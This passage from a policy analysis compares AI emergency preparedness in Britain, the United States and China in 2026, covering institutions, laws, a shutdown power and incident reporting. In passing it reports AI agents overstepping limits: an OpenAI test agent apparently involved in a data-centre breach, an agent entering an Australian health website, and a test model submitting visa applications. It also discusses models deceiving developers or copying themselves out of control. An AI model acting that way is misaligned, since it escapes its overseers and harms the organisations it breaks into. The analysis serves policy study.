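The office warns that AI could cause "serious, potentially even existential harms" if governments do not intervene. It adds that AI systems operating outside human control could do significant harm even if their abilities do not improve dramatically. This language is much stronger than that in the guide to the risk register, and the two were published four weeks apart. They do not strictly contradict each other, because the office's scenarios are not assigned likelihoods and are not a statement of policy. But a minister who read only the register would have little reason to ask for an AI emergency plan.

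The scenarios leave out anything the British government might do, so that departments can test their own policies against them. Mengesha and colleagues object that the scenarios describe possible worlds but not the actions a government would need to take. The scenarios could be combined with the team's own library of crises. When the team compared the two, every crisis fitted at least two of the five futures, although most fitted Take-Off better than Slow Burn.

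### What the AI Security Institute does, and who lets it

The AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside the science department. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, created it in 2023, and it has tested frontier models since that November. The UK Government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the Institute's staff working directly with developers to find and fix vulnerabilities before a model is in wide use. The Institute also publishes research and helps the national security agencies prepare for new threats. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the Institute calls itself the largest government team in the world working on AI safety and security.

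The AI Security Institute has considerable resources by government standards. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report, says the US equivalent receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the Institute's budget, which implies about $80 million a year for the Institute. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* described the Institute as a blueprint for other governments and quoted Sunak's view that companies can't "mark their own homework".

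But the Institute can only test the models that developers give it. In early September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, from all but vetted American organisations. When the opposition raised this in Parliament on 9 September, the Cabinet Office replied that the Institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week, as LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* reported.

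LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences 'likely, if not inevitable', minister warns*, a Press Association report from October, describes the interruption to the Institute's access as a White House ban on British access to the latest models from major American firms, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The Astra test suggests that the ban either began after early September or did not cover everything at first. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, lobbied against it, and the Institute had its access back by 12 October. The Institute was also testing Google's Gemini, which Google had planned to restrict to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts.

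The episode lasted weeks at most, but it matters for preparedness because access depended on goodwill before and after it. Britain has the staff to examine a dangerous model but no assurance that it will be allowed to. If an unreleased American model turned up on British computers during another such ban, the Institute might never have examined it. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the Institute as being in a delicate position while calls for regulation grow louder. A body that depends on companies' cooperation may find it awkward to support binding rules for them, though the Institute's November letter to the prime minister shows that it can be blunt.

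### The refusal of a shutdown power

In early September the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers the security of essential services. The amendment would give the state the power to intervene when an AI model malfunctions. He argued that the government lacked a clear legal power to order an emergency shutdown.

On 11 September the government rejected the call for a "kill switch". A spokesperson said in LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026) that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models at home would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. The spokesperson also said that companies were responsible for making their products safe, and pointed to the Institute's work and the Bill. Officials left open the possibility of "further targeted interventions",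 provided they were proportionate.

The government is right that Britain cannot switch off a model running in Texas. The power under discussion would have been useful in a narrower case, where an AI system is running on computers in Britain and the company that owns them will not or cannot act. The Bill would regulate the security of data centres in Britain anyway, so the refusal leaves a gap where a British order could be effective.

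Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary regulations in a serious emergency, and these might cover data centres. But someone would have to draft the regulations during the crisis and show that the legal test for an emergency was met, which could be difficult on the first night, when the facts are unclear. The Cabinet Office has asked for views on the Act ahead of a review, which would be a good time to clarify ministers' powers over data centres.

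### The measures of 12 October

Narayan had begun attending Cabinet by September. In his first speech after that, on 12 October, he referred to the case in Australia, where an AI agent had got into a government health website, and said it was "likely, if not inevitable" that somebody would breach Britain's own cyber defences.

ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* lists the measures the government published with the speech: more use of frontier AI to strengthen the state's defences, possible changes to the Bill, better preparation for serious incidents involving autonomous systems, and a study of how to identify and report such incidents and near misses. Narayan also asked developers not to release systems whose risks they could not control.

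Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, noted that stronger protections would be "considered", changes to the Bill "explored" and near-miss reporting "looked at". She found no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. She added that even incident reporting might apply only to the operators of essential services that are attacked.

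Her last point is probably the most serious. In July, a duty on victims to disclose incidents would have produced a report from Hugging Face only after the break-in, and only OpenAI could have reported the earlier near misses. A Commons committee had also asked ministers, in a letter published by UK Parliament, what reporting requirements applied to incidents like the one at Hugging Face, and whether they still considered voluntary commitments sufficient.

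The criticism applies less to the first measure, which is useful preventive work. The October plan would extend two pilot schemes that had already used frontier AI to find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in government systems.

The companies were not openly resisting rules. In evidence to a Commons committee that week, OpenAI wrote that democratic governments must ultimately determine the safeguards, and Anthropic wrote that governments must set the rules. A company risks little by calling for regulation in general terms, and neither statement commits the company to any particular duty. But the statements make it harder for ministers to blame the industry for the lack of such duties.

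### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

In the last full week of November, a cyberattack hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, and forced some of its services offline. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs on 30 November that the attackers had used AI tools.

Accounts differ on how sure the government is that AI was used in the attack. The Associated Press quotes Burnham as saying that it was "enabled using AI tools". The official version, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, is more cautious, stating that the attack's speed and nature "suggested" AI and that investigations were continuing. The authorities had not established who was responsible. Nothing published so far indicates that an AI agent acted on its own, as one did in July, so for now it looks like people used AI as a tool.

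Burnham also said there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the figure refers to attacks reported to the National Cyber Security Centre. Part of this alarming increase may come from investigators looking harder for signs of AI, a problem Bengio and colleagues noted in earlier statistics.

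The government began three inquiries. One is looking for the cause of the attack, and an expert-led review will draw lessons for other departments. For the third, the head of the civil service is to commission a rapid check of every department's cyber defences. Such inquiries are part of the recovery phase, and starting them within days is a good sign. However, the check on defences would have been more useful in October, when the AI minister was predicting a breach.

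### The Institute's letter and the statement of 30 November

Burnham was appearing before the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of the House of Commons committees. He brought a four-page letter, dated the day before, from the Institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. The government published it that afternoon, and the Institute also released it as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

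The letter concerns recursive self-improvement. AI companies increasingly use their models to build the next ones, and the directors write that improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months" (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). They are "highly uncertain" but believe that AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control it. They also see no reliable evidence that present safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

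The Institute's own tests give the directors' warning some support. The Institute had found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete unaided was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still. But progress in hacking does not show that AI can take over AI research. The warning should carry weight as the judgement of well-placed experts, with the uncertainty they attach to it.

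According to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which relays a Politico report, the letter says that signs of self-improvement may appear only after the process has begun. Many proposals for AI preparedness rely on agreed warning signs to trigger action. If the directors are right, a government that waits for such a sign will start late, so it should have the basic arrangements ready beforehand.

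Burnham answered mostly with institutions and diplomacy. He set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair himself. He also promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain presides over the G20 group of large economies in 2027, with the aim of agreeing a "Manchester Compact" on four principles:

- People can control AI systems, notice when they go wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
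- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The second principle goes further than anything the government has proposed for Britain, where developers do not have to report incidents. The leaders' summit is in November 2027, and Burnham said the world could not wait until then. The Institute is to publish details of possible international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Britain is offering other countries its expertise in the meantime.

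Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) describes the presidency as an opportunity to secure global guardrails but argues that Britain needs American and Chinese support. The United States will be hard to persuade, since President Trump has publicly dismissed the need for such guardrails. An agreement without the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, would have limited effect on how they build their models.

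### The money and the Bill

The autumn Budget set aside £500 million, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. Downing Street says the new money is for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. It does not say how the money will be divided or how many years it will cover. The sum is large next to the Institute's annual budget, but most of it could go on ordinary cybersecurity, which would help against criminals but do less against a loss of control over AI.

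The main piece of legislation, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, would tighten security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extend them to data centres and to companies that run other organisations' IT. Operators would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours and would face tougher fines for neglecting security. In October the Bill was before the House of Lords, and at the end of November the government was still promising to pass it.

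The 24-hour rule would give the state a quick, compulsory flow of information from the organisations most likely to be hit, which it now lacks. Two large gaps would remain. AI developers have no duties under the Bill as the government describes it, and the government itself is not covered. Ministers have promised an amendment committing them to review whether public services should come under the new rules. Until such a review leads to a change, the law that ministers cite in response to the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions would not cover an attack of that kind.

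A National Cyber Action Plan is due on 9 December. In early December 2026, the main measures stood as follows:

| Measure | State of progress |
|---|---|
| Test of the state's 23 response capabilities | Done; results not public |
| Institute's access to American models | Restored by October; no legal guarantee |
| Use of AI to find weaknesses in government systems | Two pilots done; expansion planned |
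| Cabinet committee on AI | Announced on 30 November |
| £500 million of new money | In the Budget; no published breakdown |
| 24-hour reporting of serious cyberattacks | In a Bill that is not yet law |
| Coverage of government services by the Bill | Review promised |
| Reporting of AI incidents and near misses | Under study |
| Manchester Compact | Goal for November 2027 |
| Power to order a shutdown | Refused on 11 September |

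### Britain and the unreleased model

Suppose the cloud company in the earlier example is in Britain, and its engineer finds the unknown model late on a Friday.

Detection would depend on the engineer. The Institute might recognise the model if its developer had already shared it, which no law requires. Once the Bill is in force, a data centre would have to report a serious attack within 24 hours, but it is not clear that renting computers under a false name counts as an attack on the data centre. The company would probably call the National Cyber Security Centre anyway, but for now Britain would be relying on it to do so and on the developer to be frank.

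Britain has a good general system for deciding who takes charge in an emergency. A lead department runs each type of emergency, and the Cabinet Office takes over the gravest ones through COBR, the government's crisis committee. In June 2026 a minister told Parliament that the crisis manual now stated this explicitly, so that every department would know its role in a catastrophe (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The minister's example was a national power cut, which the energy department would handle. Loss of control of AI is not on the list of acute risks, so it does not get a lead department through that list. The science department is the most likely candidate because it houses the AI Security Institute and keeps the AI risk register, but the cyber agency and the Cabinet Office would also have good claims. Officials could settle this quickly. The country's largest recent exercise, Pegasus, was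 about a pandemic, so it did not test who would lead the response to a loss of control.

If the cloud company refused to close the account, no official would clearly have the power to order the closure, because the government rejected that power in September. Ministers could try emergency regulations under the 2004 Act or put pressure on the company, and pressure would often work.

Telling the public is probably what Britain would do best. In January 2026 the Cabinet Office sent two emergency alerts about a storm to about 500,000 people in Cornwall and the Isles of Scilly, so the technical means exist. In April, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), a letter to business leaders, warned that new AI models could do hacking work that used to require rare skills. Burnham disclosed the suspected role of AI in the November attack within about a week, before investigators knew who was behind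 it. A warning about a runaway model would be harder to write, because officials would have to rely on whatever the Institute and the developer could find out over a weekend.

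## The United States: voluntary accords, state laws and a federal task force

The British government refused a shutdown power partly on the grounds that blocking a model at home would not stop people using it elsewhere. That reason carries less weight in the United States, where most of the leading developers have their headquarters and would be subject to a law on reporting or shutdown. In early December 2026, however, no federal law required AI developers to report dangerous incidents. The federal government relied on voluntary agreements, most of them months old, while a task force considered whether to go further. A few states had passed their own laws.

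### The 2024 study and the AI Action Plan

The 2024 study *AI Emergency Preparedness* examines three cases: an AI system that escapes human control, a foreign actor who steals a powerful model, and users who bypass a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. It recommends that the federal government get better at following AI progress, identifying threats to national security, and preparing response plans for plausible threats and worst cases.

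The government is better able to follow AI progress than it was in 2024, mainly because it set up a classified process in June 2026 for measuring what new models can do. Identifying threats still depends largely on what companies report, and officials only began building a system to receive those reports in October. Response plans are the least advanced. The new task force's remit includes drawing up "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*, but its report is not due until February 2027.

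Part of the delay was deliberate. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump cancelled President Biden's order asking developers to evaluate the safety of their models and report on those with possible military uses. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) describes the administration's first year as a systematic dismantling of its predecessor's safety work. The government's testing body, the Commerce Department's US AI Safety Institute, survived but was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

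A month later the White House published its AI Action Plan, which is mainly a programme for faster development. It also gave CAISI the job of testing frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers. For incidents, the plan builds on ordinary cybersecurity practice. It calls for CISA, the agency that protects the country's computer infrastructure, to revise its response playbooks to cover AI systems, and for the Commerce Department to work with industry on bringing AI into the standards and methods of incident response teams. These measures would help a hospital whose AI software an intruder had tampered with, but they would help less against an agent that nobody controls because, as the Center for a New American Security found, the plan left questions about authority open.

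Congress has treated the plan as a starting point for legislation. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), the charter for a January hearing with White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, lists informing future laws among the hearing's purposes. In its defence authorisation act of December 2025, Congress ordered the Pentagon to create an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee to look ahead at advanced AI, including systems that might match human abilities across most tasks. The committee deals with the armed forces, so another body would have to handle a civilian emergency.

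### An early look at new models

According to Axios, the abilities of the newest models had pushed the White House towards a more active policy by May 2026. Trump signed an executive order on 2 June. According to the House Republican Policy Committee (2026), the order sets up classified tests of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The results determine which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to these models before release, and the order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing.

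The government has up to 30 days for this early look. An earlier version of the order allowed 90, and Trump rejected it hours before he was due to sign it. He told reporters he did not want to "get in the way" of the country's lead. His adviser David Sacks called the shorter period a game changer because companies could take part without delaying their releases, as Breaking Defense (2026) reported.

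Thirty days is enough time to warn the operators of essential systems about a dangerous new hacking ability and to fix some of the weaknesses it exposes. But the benchmark measures cyber abilities, so it could miss a model that is dangerous mainly because it knows biology or evades oversight. The journalists Sanger and Volz point out that the review does not cover open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. A review before release also would not have covered OpenAI's prototype in the Hugging Face breach. The government kept the details of the testing framework private, so outsiders have trouble judging the rest. Smaller AI companies resented this secrecy, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026).

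Defence and intelligence agencies received separate orders that month. Axios reported that they had until October to create a programme with frontier AI companies to share intelligence about threats, attack AI systems together to find weaknesses, and help secure the most advanced ones. They also had three months to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

These orders spread responsibility widely. The National Security Council, the president's staff for security policy, would normally coordinate such work, but Horizon Launchpad's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?* notes that the June order gives it no role. Under the separate national security memorandum, the national security adviser, Marco Rubio, reviews several documents before publication, including a joint AI security strategy, but this is a narrower role than running the response to an emergency.

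### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord at the White House. The companies promised internal controls on their models and outside auditors to check them. The accord is voluntary, although Trump has called it "morally binding".

The promises became more specific on 3 December, when officials met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), a Reuters report, gives the dates the White House announced:

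| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of models |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent committee of the board meet to review compliance |

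The controls fit the events of July closely, and a team assigned to look for such intrusions might have connected the warnings of May and June. Awkwardly, though, the auditors are to start a month before there are minimum standards to audit against, whereas financial auditors work to detailed standards backed by a regulator. A company that misses a date under the accord faces embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure, but no fine.

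Neither Microsoft nor Amazon signed the accord, so its controls would not bind them. Both rent out computing power on a very large scale, which makes them among the companies most likely to find an escaped AI model on their machines.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced a federal AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who coordinates the country's spy agencies. According to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

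The Hindustan Times, drawing on accounts of the charter, reported that Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members, and that David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government. The charter covers AI risks to finance, energy, transport, farming, water and emergency services, along with biosecurity. Within 120 days, the Force must send Trump a report on those risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of too much regulation.

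The report is due about 12 February 2027. The deadline runs from 15 October, when the Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. Counting from the announcement would give a date of about 1 February. At the same meeting, the Force commissioned a separate report from the president's council of science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use technology, and "model control and accountability". Loss of control belongs under the third subject.

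The Force had already dealt with its first case, in which a test model at Anthropic submitted visa applications. That week, its leaders told AI companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of such incidents or inadequate efforts to correct them. Michael is to build a system for AI companies to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards), according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

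Without a legal deadline, it is hard to say what counts as delay. Companies still have some reason to heed the warning, because Ferguson's agency can investigate those that mislead the public, and few developers want a quarrel with the administration. But a company that is unsure whether an incident is serious, as OpenAI was in June, can stay silent without clearly breaking any federal rule.

The charter includes the question of whether the law should require AI companies to notify the government of breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass safeguards. This may be the most important question before the Force. The Force did not discuss any new laws at its first meeting, and Clayton has said he expects governance to develop through dialogue, with the risk management methods of financial regulators as a model. If the Force recommends a notification requirement, some of the drafting is already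 done, because the voluntary practices that US agencies published on 16 October define control incidents and near misses.

Democratic Representatives Lori Trahan and Josh Gottheimer doubt that the Force will achieve much. Trahan said it lacked a lasting strategy with authority from Congress, and Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce concrete protections or serve as public relations. Trahan's objection would be hard to answer even with a good report, because a president can quickly dissolve a task force he created.

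On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force, to coordinate investigations and serve as the department's contact with Clayton's group. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes the task force's purpose as protecting American AI from misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. It would help more with a stolen model than with one that had copied itself, because prosecutors need a person or organisation to charge.

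### What the states require

State law requires reporting that federal law does not. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

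Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The summaries partly close the gap around unreleased models like OpenAI's prototype. SB 53 also protects employees who warn of catastrophic dangers, a protection Somani and colleagues had asked governments to consider.

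The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get round controls may also count, but only if it occurs outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody. OpenAI might have had to report it as deception, though its lawyers could have argued otherwise. The law would almost certainly not have covered the warning signs of May and June. The reporting deadline would have made little difference in any case, because OpenAI publicly disclosed its agents' link to the attack one day after finding it.

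The emergency office can pass the reports it receives to the governor, the legislature or federal agencies. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer. SB 53 does not let either office order a developer to stop running a model, and it does not require an outside audit. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required audits and a built-in way to shut a model down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

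New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter deadline. Large developers will have to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them, and penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A report within three days would help investigators, but a hospital in the path of a runaway agent needs a warning within hours. The delay could also be longer than three days, because the 72 hours start only once the developer has identified the incident, and OpenAI needed a week in July to trace the attack to its own agents.

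Illinois's SB 315 is a third state measure on frontier AI. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that Congress write the three measures into federal law and then bar states from making their own rules. It also wanted CAISI to be the government's main body for evaluating frontier models and measuring recursive self-improvement, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

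A bipartisan draft bill from the same month, by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, took a similar approach. It would require large developers to plan for risks before releasing a model and to report critical safety incidents to CAISI. Axios reports that the 269-page draft would give CAISI a permanent basis in law and $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, about ten times its present funding. It would also override state laws on the development of AI models for three years.

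One federal office with technical staff would be a better place to send an urgent report than several state offices, particularly when the affected computers are scattered across the country. But if Congress overrode the state laws before a federal duty took effect, developers would have no legal duty to report until it did. The Justice Department could create the same gap through the courts. Its new task force has absorbed an earlier one, announced in January 2026, whose job was to challenge state AI laws.

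### The encryption warning of December

In the first days of December, the government had to respond to a danger that AI companies themselves had found. It concerned encryption, which banks, messaging apps and power grids all use to scramble data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Much encryption relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in any useful time, but a large enough quantum computer could solve some of them. Governments have therefore begun moving to "post-quantum" methods, which should resist both kinds of computer.

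On 30 November Anthropic published research by one of its models on a possible attack against lattice cryptography, a family of post-quantum methods. The company said the findings had no practical consequences for today's security but lowered long-term confidence in some of those methods. It had shown the results to outside cryptographers and the US government before publishing them.

On the Wednesday, the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in current use. The agencies assessed that these did not present "an immediate and widespread threat", according to the text the NSA published. The same day, the NSA issued a sharper advisory of its own, which called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat" and told operators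 of the most sensitive military and intelligence networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption.

The agencies did not say what the companies had found. A US official said that the warning concerned a different discovery from Anthropic's but declined to name the companies, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The guidance is consistent with that account because it leaves the government's lattice-based standards unchanged.

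*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) describes NSA instructions to find and remove several unapproved cryptographic methods, including some that websites, software makers and cryptocurrencies use widely. The NSA did not say that anyone had broken these methods. Operators who cannot upgrade yet may use larger versions of established methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA, for the time being. They should isolate and monitor any system they cannot fix at once, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. One reason to hurry is that spies can collect encrypted data now and decrypt it years later.

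The same day, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle issued a joint statement supporting the government (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). On Thursday the Super Intelligence Force and the accord's signatories repeated the assessment that there was no immediate and widespread threat.

The response was coordinated reasonably well. Companies told the government before the public, three agencies agreed on an assessment, and the most exposed operators received specific instructions, which officials in the European exercises had found most useful. The public message was less successful. On the same day, people could read that the threat was significant and that it was not immediate, and neither warning identified the affected systems. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark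 confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption and complained of confusion. Withholding the details was defensible, since they might have helped an attacker, but the agencies could have explained more clearly how the threat could be significant but not immediate.

The case was also unusually easy, because there was no attacker to stop and the government already had a plan. An executive order of June 2026 had set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for protecting the most valuable systems and 2035 for finishing the move, so the NSA only had to tell people to go faster. If an AI agent were spreading between data centres, officials would have only hours to act and no such plan to speed up.

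### Losing the lead as the larger danger

The administration avoids stricter rules mainly because of competition with China. When a reporter asked Trump in September whether he was concerned about AI leading to human extinction, he said no. He was concerned instead that the country would be "in a very bad position" if it did not win at AI. Sacks dismissed the public warnings of Jacob Coxon, an engineer who had resigned from Anthropic, as a coordinated media operation to frighten people into accepting heavy regulation. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, blamed the cybersecurity industry for stirring up fear.

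There is a serious argument behind this. If American companies slowed down and Chinese companies did not, a rival state would eventually control the most capable systems, and the United States would have less influence over how anyone used them. American experts would also have less access to the systems they most needed to study. A rule that caused the country to lose its lead could therefore make the world more dangerous, even if it made American models safer.

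Critics reply that the risk is too high to ignore. Sanger and Volz cite Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the risk of mass extinction over the next decade above 10%. They contrast this with Vice President Dick Cheney's "1 percent doctrine", under which the government had to act against even a remote chance of nuclear terrorism. Nobody can verify Hubinger's estimate, and the comparison is uncomfortable for both sides because many Americans came to regret what the government did after 2001. Ben Buchanan of Johns Hopkins University argues, without relying on any particular number, that a government can respond to an exponentially improving technology only "too early or too late", and that the world has already missed its chance to be early.

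Michael Garcia, who worked on policy at CISA until June 2026, also criticized how the administration makes decisions. He said that officials were afraid of getting ahead of the president, and that technology executives called Trump to complain about possible new policies, which the government then changed or dropped. This could stall even measures that nobody in the White House opposes on principle.

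The dispute is mostly about whether to slow AI development, but much of preparedness, such as choosing a lead agency, answering a telephone at night and rehearsing a shutdown, would barely slow it. Sacks welcomed the 30-day review for a similar reason. Mandatory reporting takes staff time and risks leaking trade secrets, but these burdens are small next to the cost of training a frontier model. The China argument also hardly applies to accidents at home, and the July attack came from an American company's own test. Washington and Beijing agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, so the administration evidently accepts that some dangers are worth preparing for during the race.

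### Emergency powers and company exercises

If an emergency came before Congress had acted, officials would have to use existing powers, some of which are very broad. The Communications Act, as Congress amended it during the Second World War, lets a president close wire communication facilities after proclaiming war or a threat of war. No president has used it against a data centre, and lawyers would dispute whether it applied. The state emergency laws that worry the Cato Institute are also broad, and nothing in them reflects how AI systems work.

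Suppose a governor used such a law to commandeer a data centre and stop one rogue agent. The same building might also run the records systems of several hospitals, and the law might set no deadline for returning it. Cato argues for setting limits in advance because governments seldom give up emergency authority easily and judges are reluctant to second-guess officials during a crisis.

One objection to tight limits is that they could leave officials without the power they needed in a case nobody had imagined. A fairly modest law could combine Cato's limits with the new emergency powers that Wilkinson and colleagues propose. It might, for example, let one named official suspend a particular AI system for three days, unless a court extended the order. It would be narrower than the old emergency statutes and probably quicker to use, because officials would not have to argue about whether it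 covered AI.

Companies will make the earliest decisions in most emergencies, and some plan to rehearse them. In its safety policy of October 2024, Anthropic committed to exercises for incidents such as a theft of model weights or a severe failure of a model's safeguards, though such a commitment is little evidence of how demanding the exercises are. In June 2024 CISA brought together more than 50 experts from government and industry, including OpenAI and Microsoft, to practise responding to a cyberattack on an AI system. That exercise tested how organisations share information, which was a weak point in July 2026.

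### The unreleased model on American computers

If the engineer who finds the unknown model works for an American cloud company, the government's chances of hearing about it depend on whom the company calls. Michael's reporting system is for AI developers, and the plans so far do not clearly extend it to companies that rent out computers. CAISI might recognise the model if its developer had already shared it under the June order, but sharing is voluntary, and an unreleased model may not have reached that stage.

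Several agencies could then claim the case. Under a 2016 presidential directive, the FBI leads the investigation of a major cyber incident, CISA helps the victims, and the intelligence director's office supplies intelligence, with the National Security Council coordinating. This would work fairly well if everyone agreed that a thief had put the model there. If the model had copied itself, CAISI would have the best technical knowledge but no authority over the other agencies. Clayton would also have difficulty taking charge, because his office coordinates intelligence and does not run operations on American computers, and the Force he chairs has so far only coordinated and advised.

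If the cloud company refused to close the account, the FBI could ask a judge for a warrant. There is a precedent for acting quickly on private computers, since in 2021 a court allowed the FBI to delete malicious code from hundreds of them in the United States without first asking their owners. But a search warrant requires evidence of a crime, and it is not obvious who has committed one when a model copies itself. No federal official has clear power to order an AI system shut down simply because it is dangerous.

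The NSA and CISA could warn other cloud companies quickly, as they warned the operators of sensitive networks in December. Speaking to the public would be harder. What the agencies said in December confused people, even though they had time to agree on the wording. If an unknown model were loose on a Friday night, they would also have to decide whether to speak before the president did.

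## China: AI incidents in the national emergency plan

China added AI security to its national emergency plan in February 2025, more than a year before the Hugging Face breach. The wording is less substantial than suggested by commentators who have since called China the first country to plan for AI incidents. But it connects AI to an emergency system that gives officials wide powers over companies, including something close to the shutdown power that Britain refused.

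### The passage on AI

The Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the *National Emergency Response Plan* to replace one from 2005. The published text mentions AI once, in an instruction to local authorities and government departments to strengthen "comprehensive monitoring" of a long list of subjects. The list starts with weather, rivers and earthquakes and ends with financial anomalies, network data security and "artificial intelligence security". The Chinese word for security also means safety, so the phrase can cover both attacks on AI systems and harm done by them.

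Under the same sentence, officials should combine expert monitoring with monitoring by the public, share what they find, and propose warnings and countermeasures when they see early signs of an emergency. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) translates part of it as "mass monitoring and prevention". This is an old term from disaster work, where villagers report cracks in a hillside before a landslide, and does not mean mass surveillance. Ordinary people are unlikely to notice an escaped AI model, but an engineer at a cloud company might.

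The plan creates a duty to watch for AI problems but no specific duty to respond to them. It sorts emergencies into natural disasters, accidents (including network security incidents), public health events, and public security events such as terrorism. AI does not appear in the list for any of these categories, though the lists are open-ended. The plan also names no lead agency for AI incidents, while it assigns epidemics to the health commission and network and data security incidents to the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Britain's position is similar in that both governments monitor AI as a source of danger but do not list it as an emergency.

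### Whether China was first

The Strategist's *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026), an article from an Australian think tank, calls China the first country to prepare explicitly for AI incidents at the national level, and the only one with a national plan for responding to an AI crisis. It also says the plan lists AI security as a potential national disaster, but the list is of things to monitor.

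The broad claim that China was first is doubtful, because the US agency CISA had rehearsed the response to an attack on an AI system in June 2024. The narrower claim that China was the first to name AI security in a national plan covering every kind of emergency may be true, but The Strategist does not compare the plan with those of other countries. The claim that China is the only country with a response plan is even weaker, because the passage contains little about how to respond.

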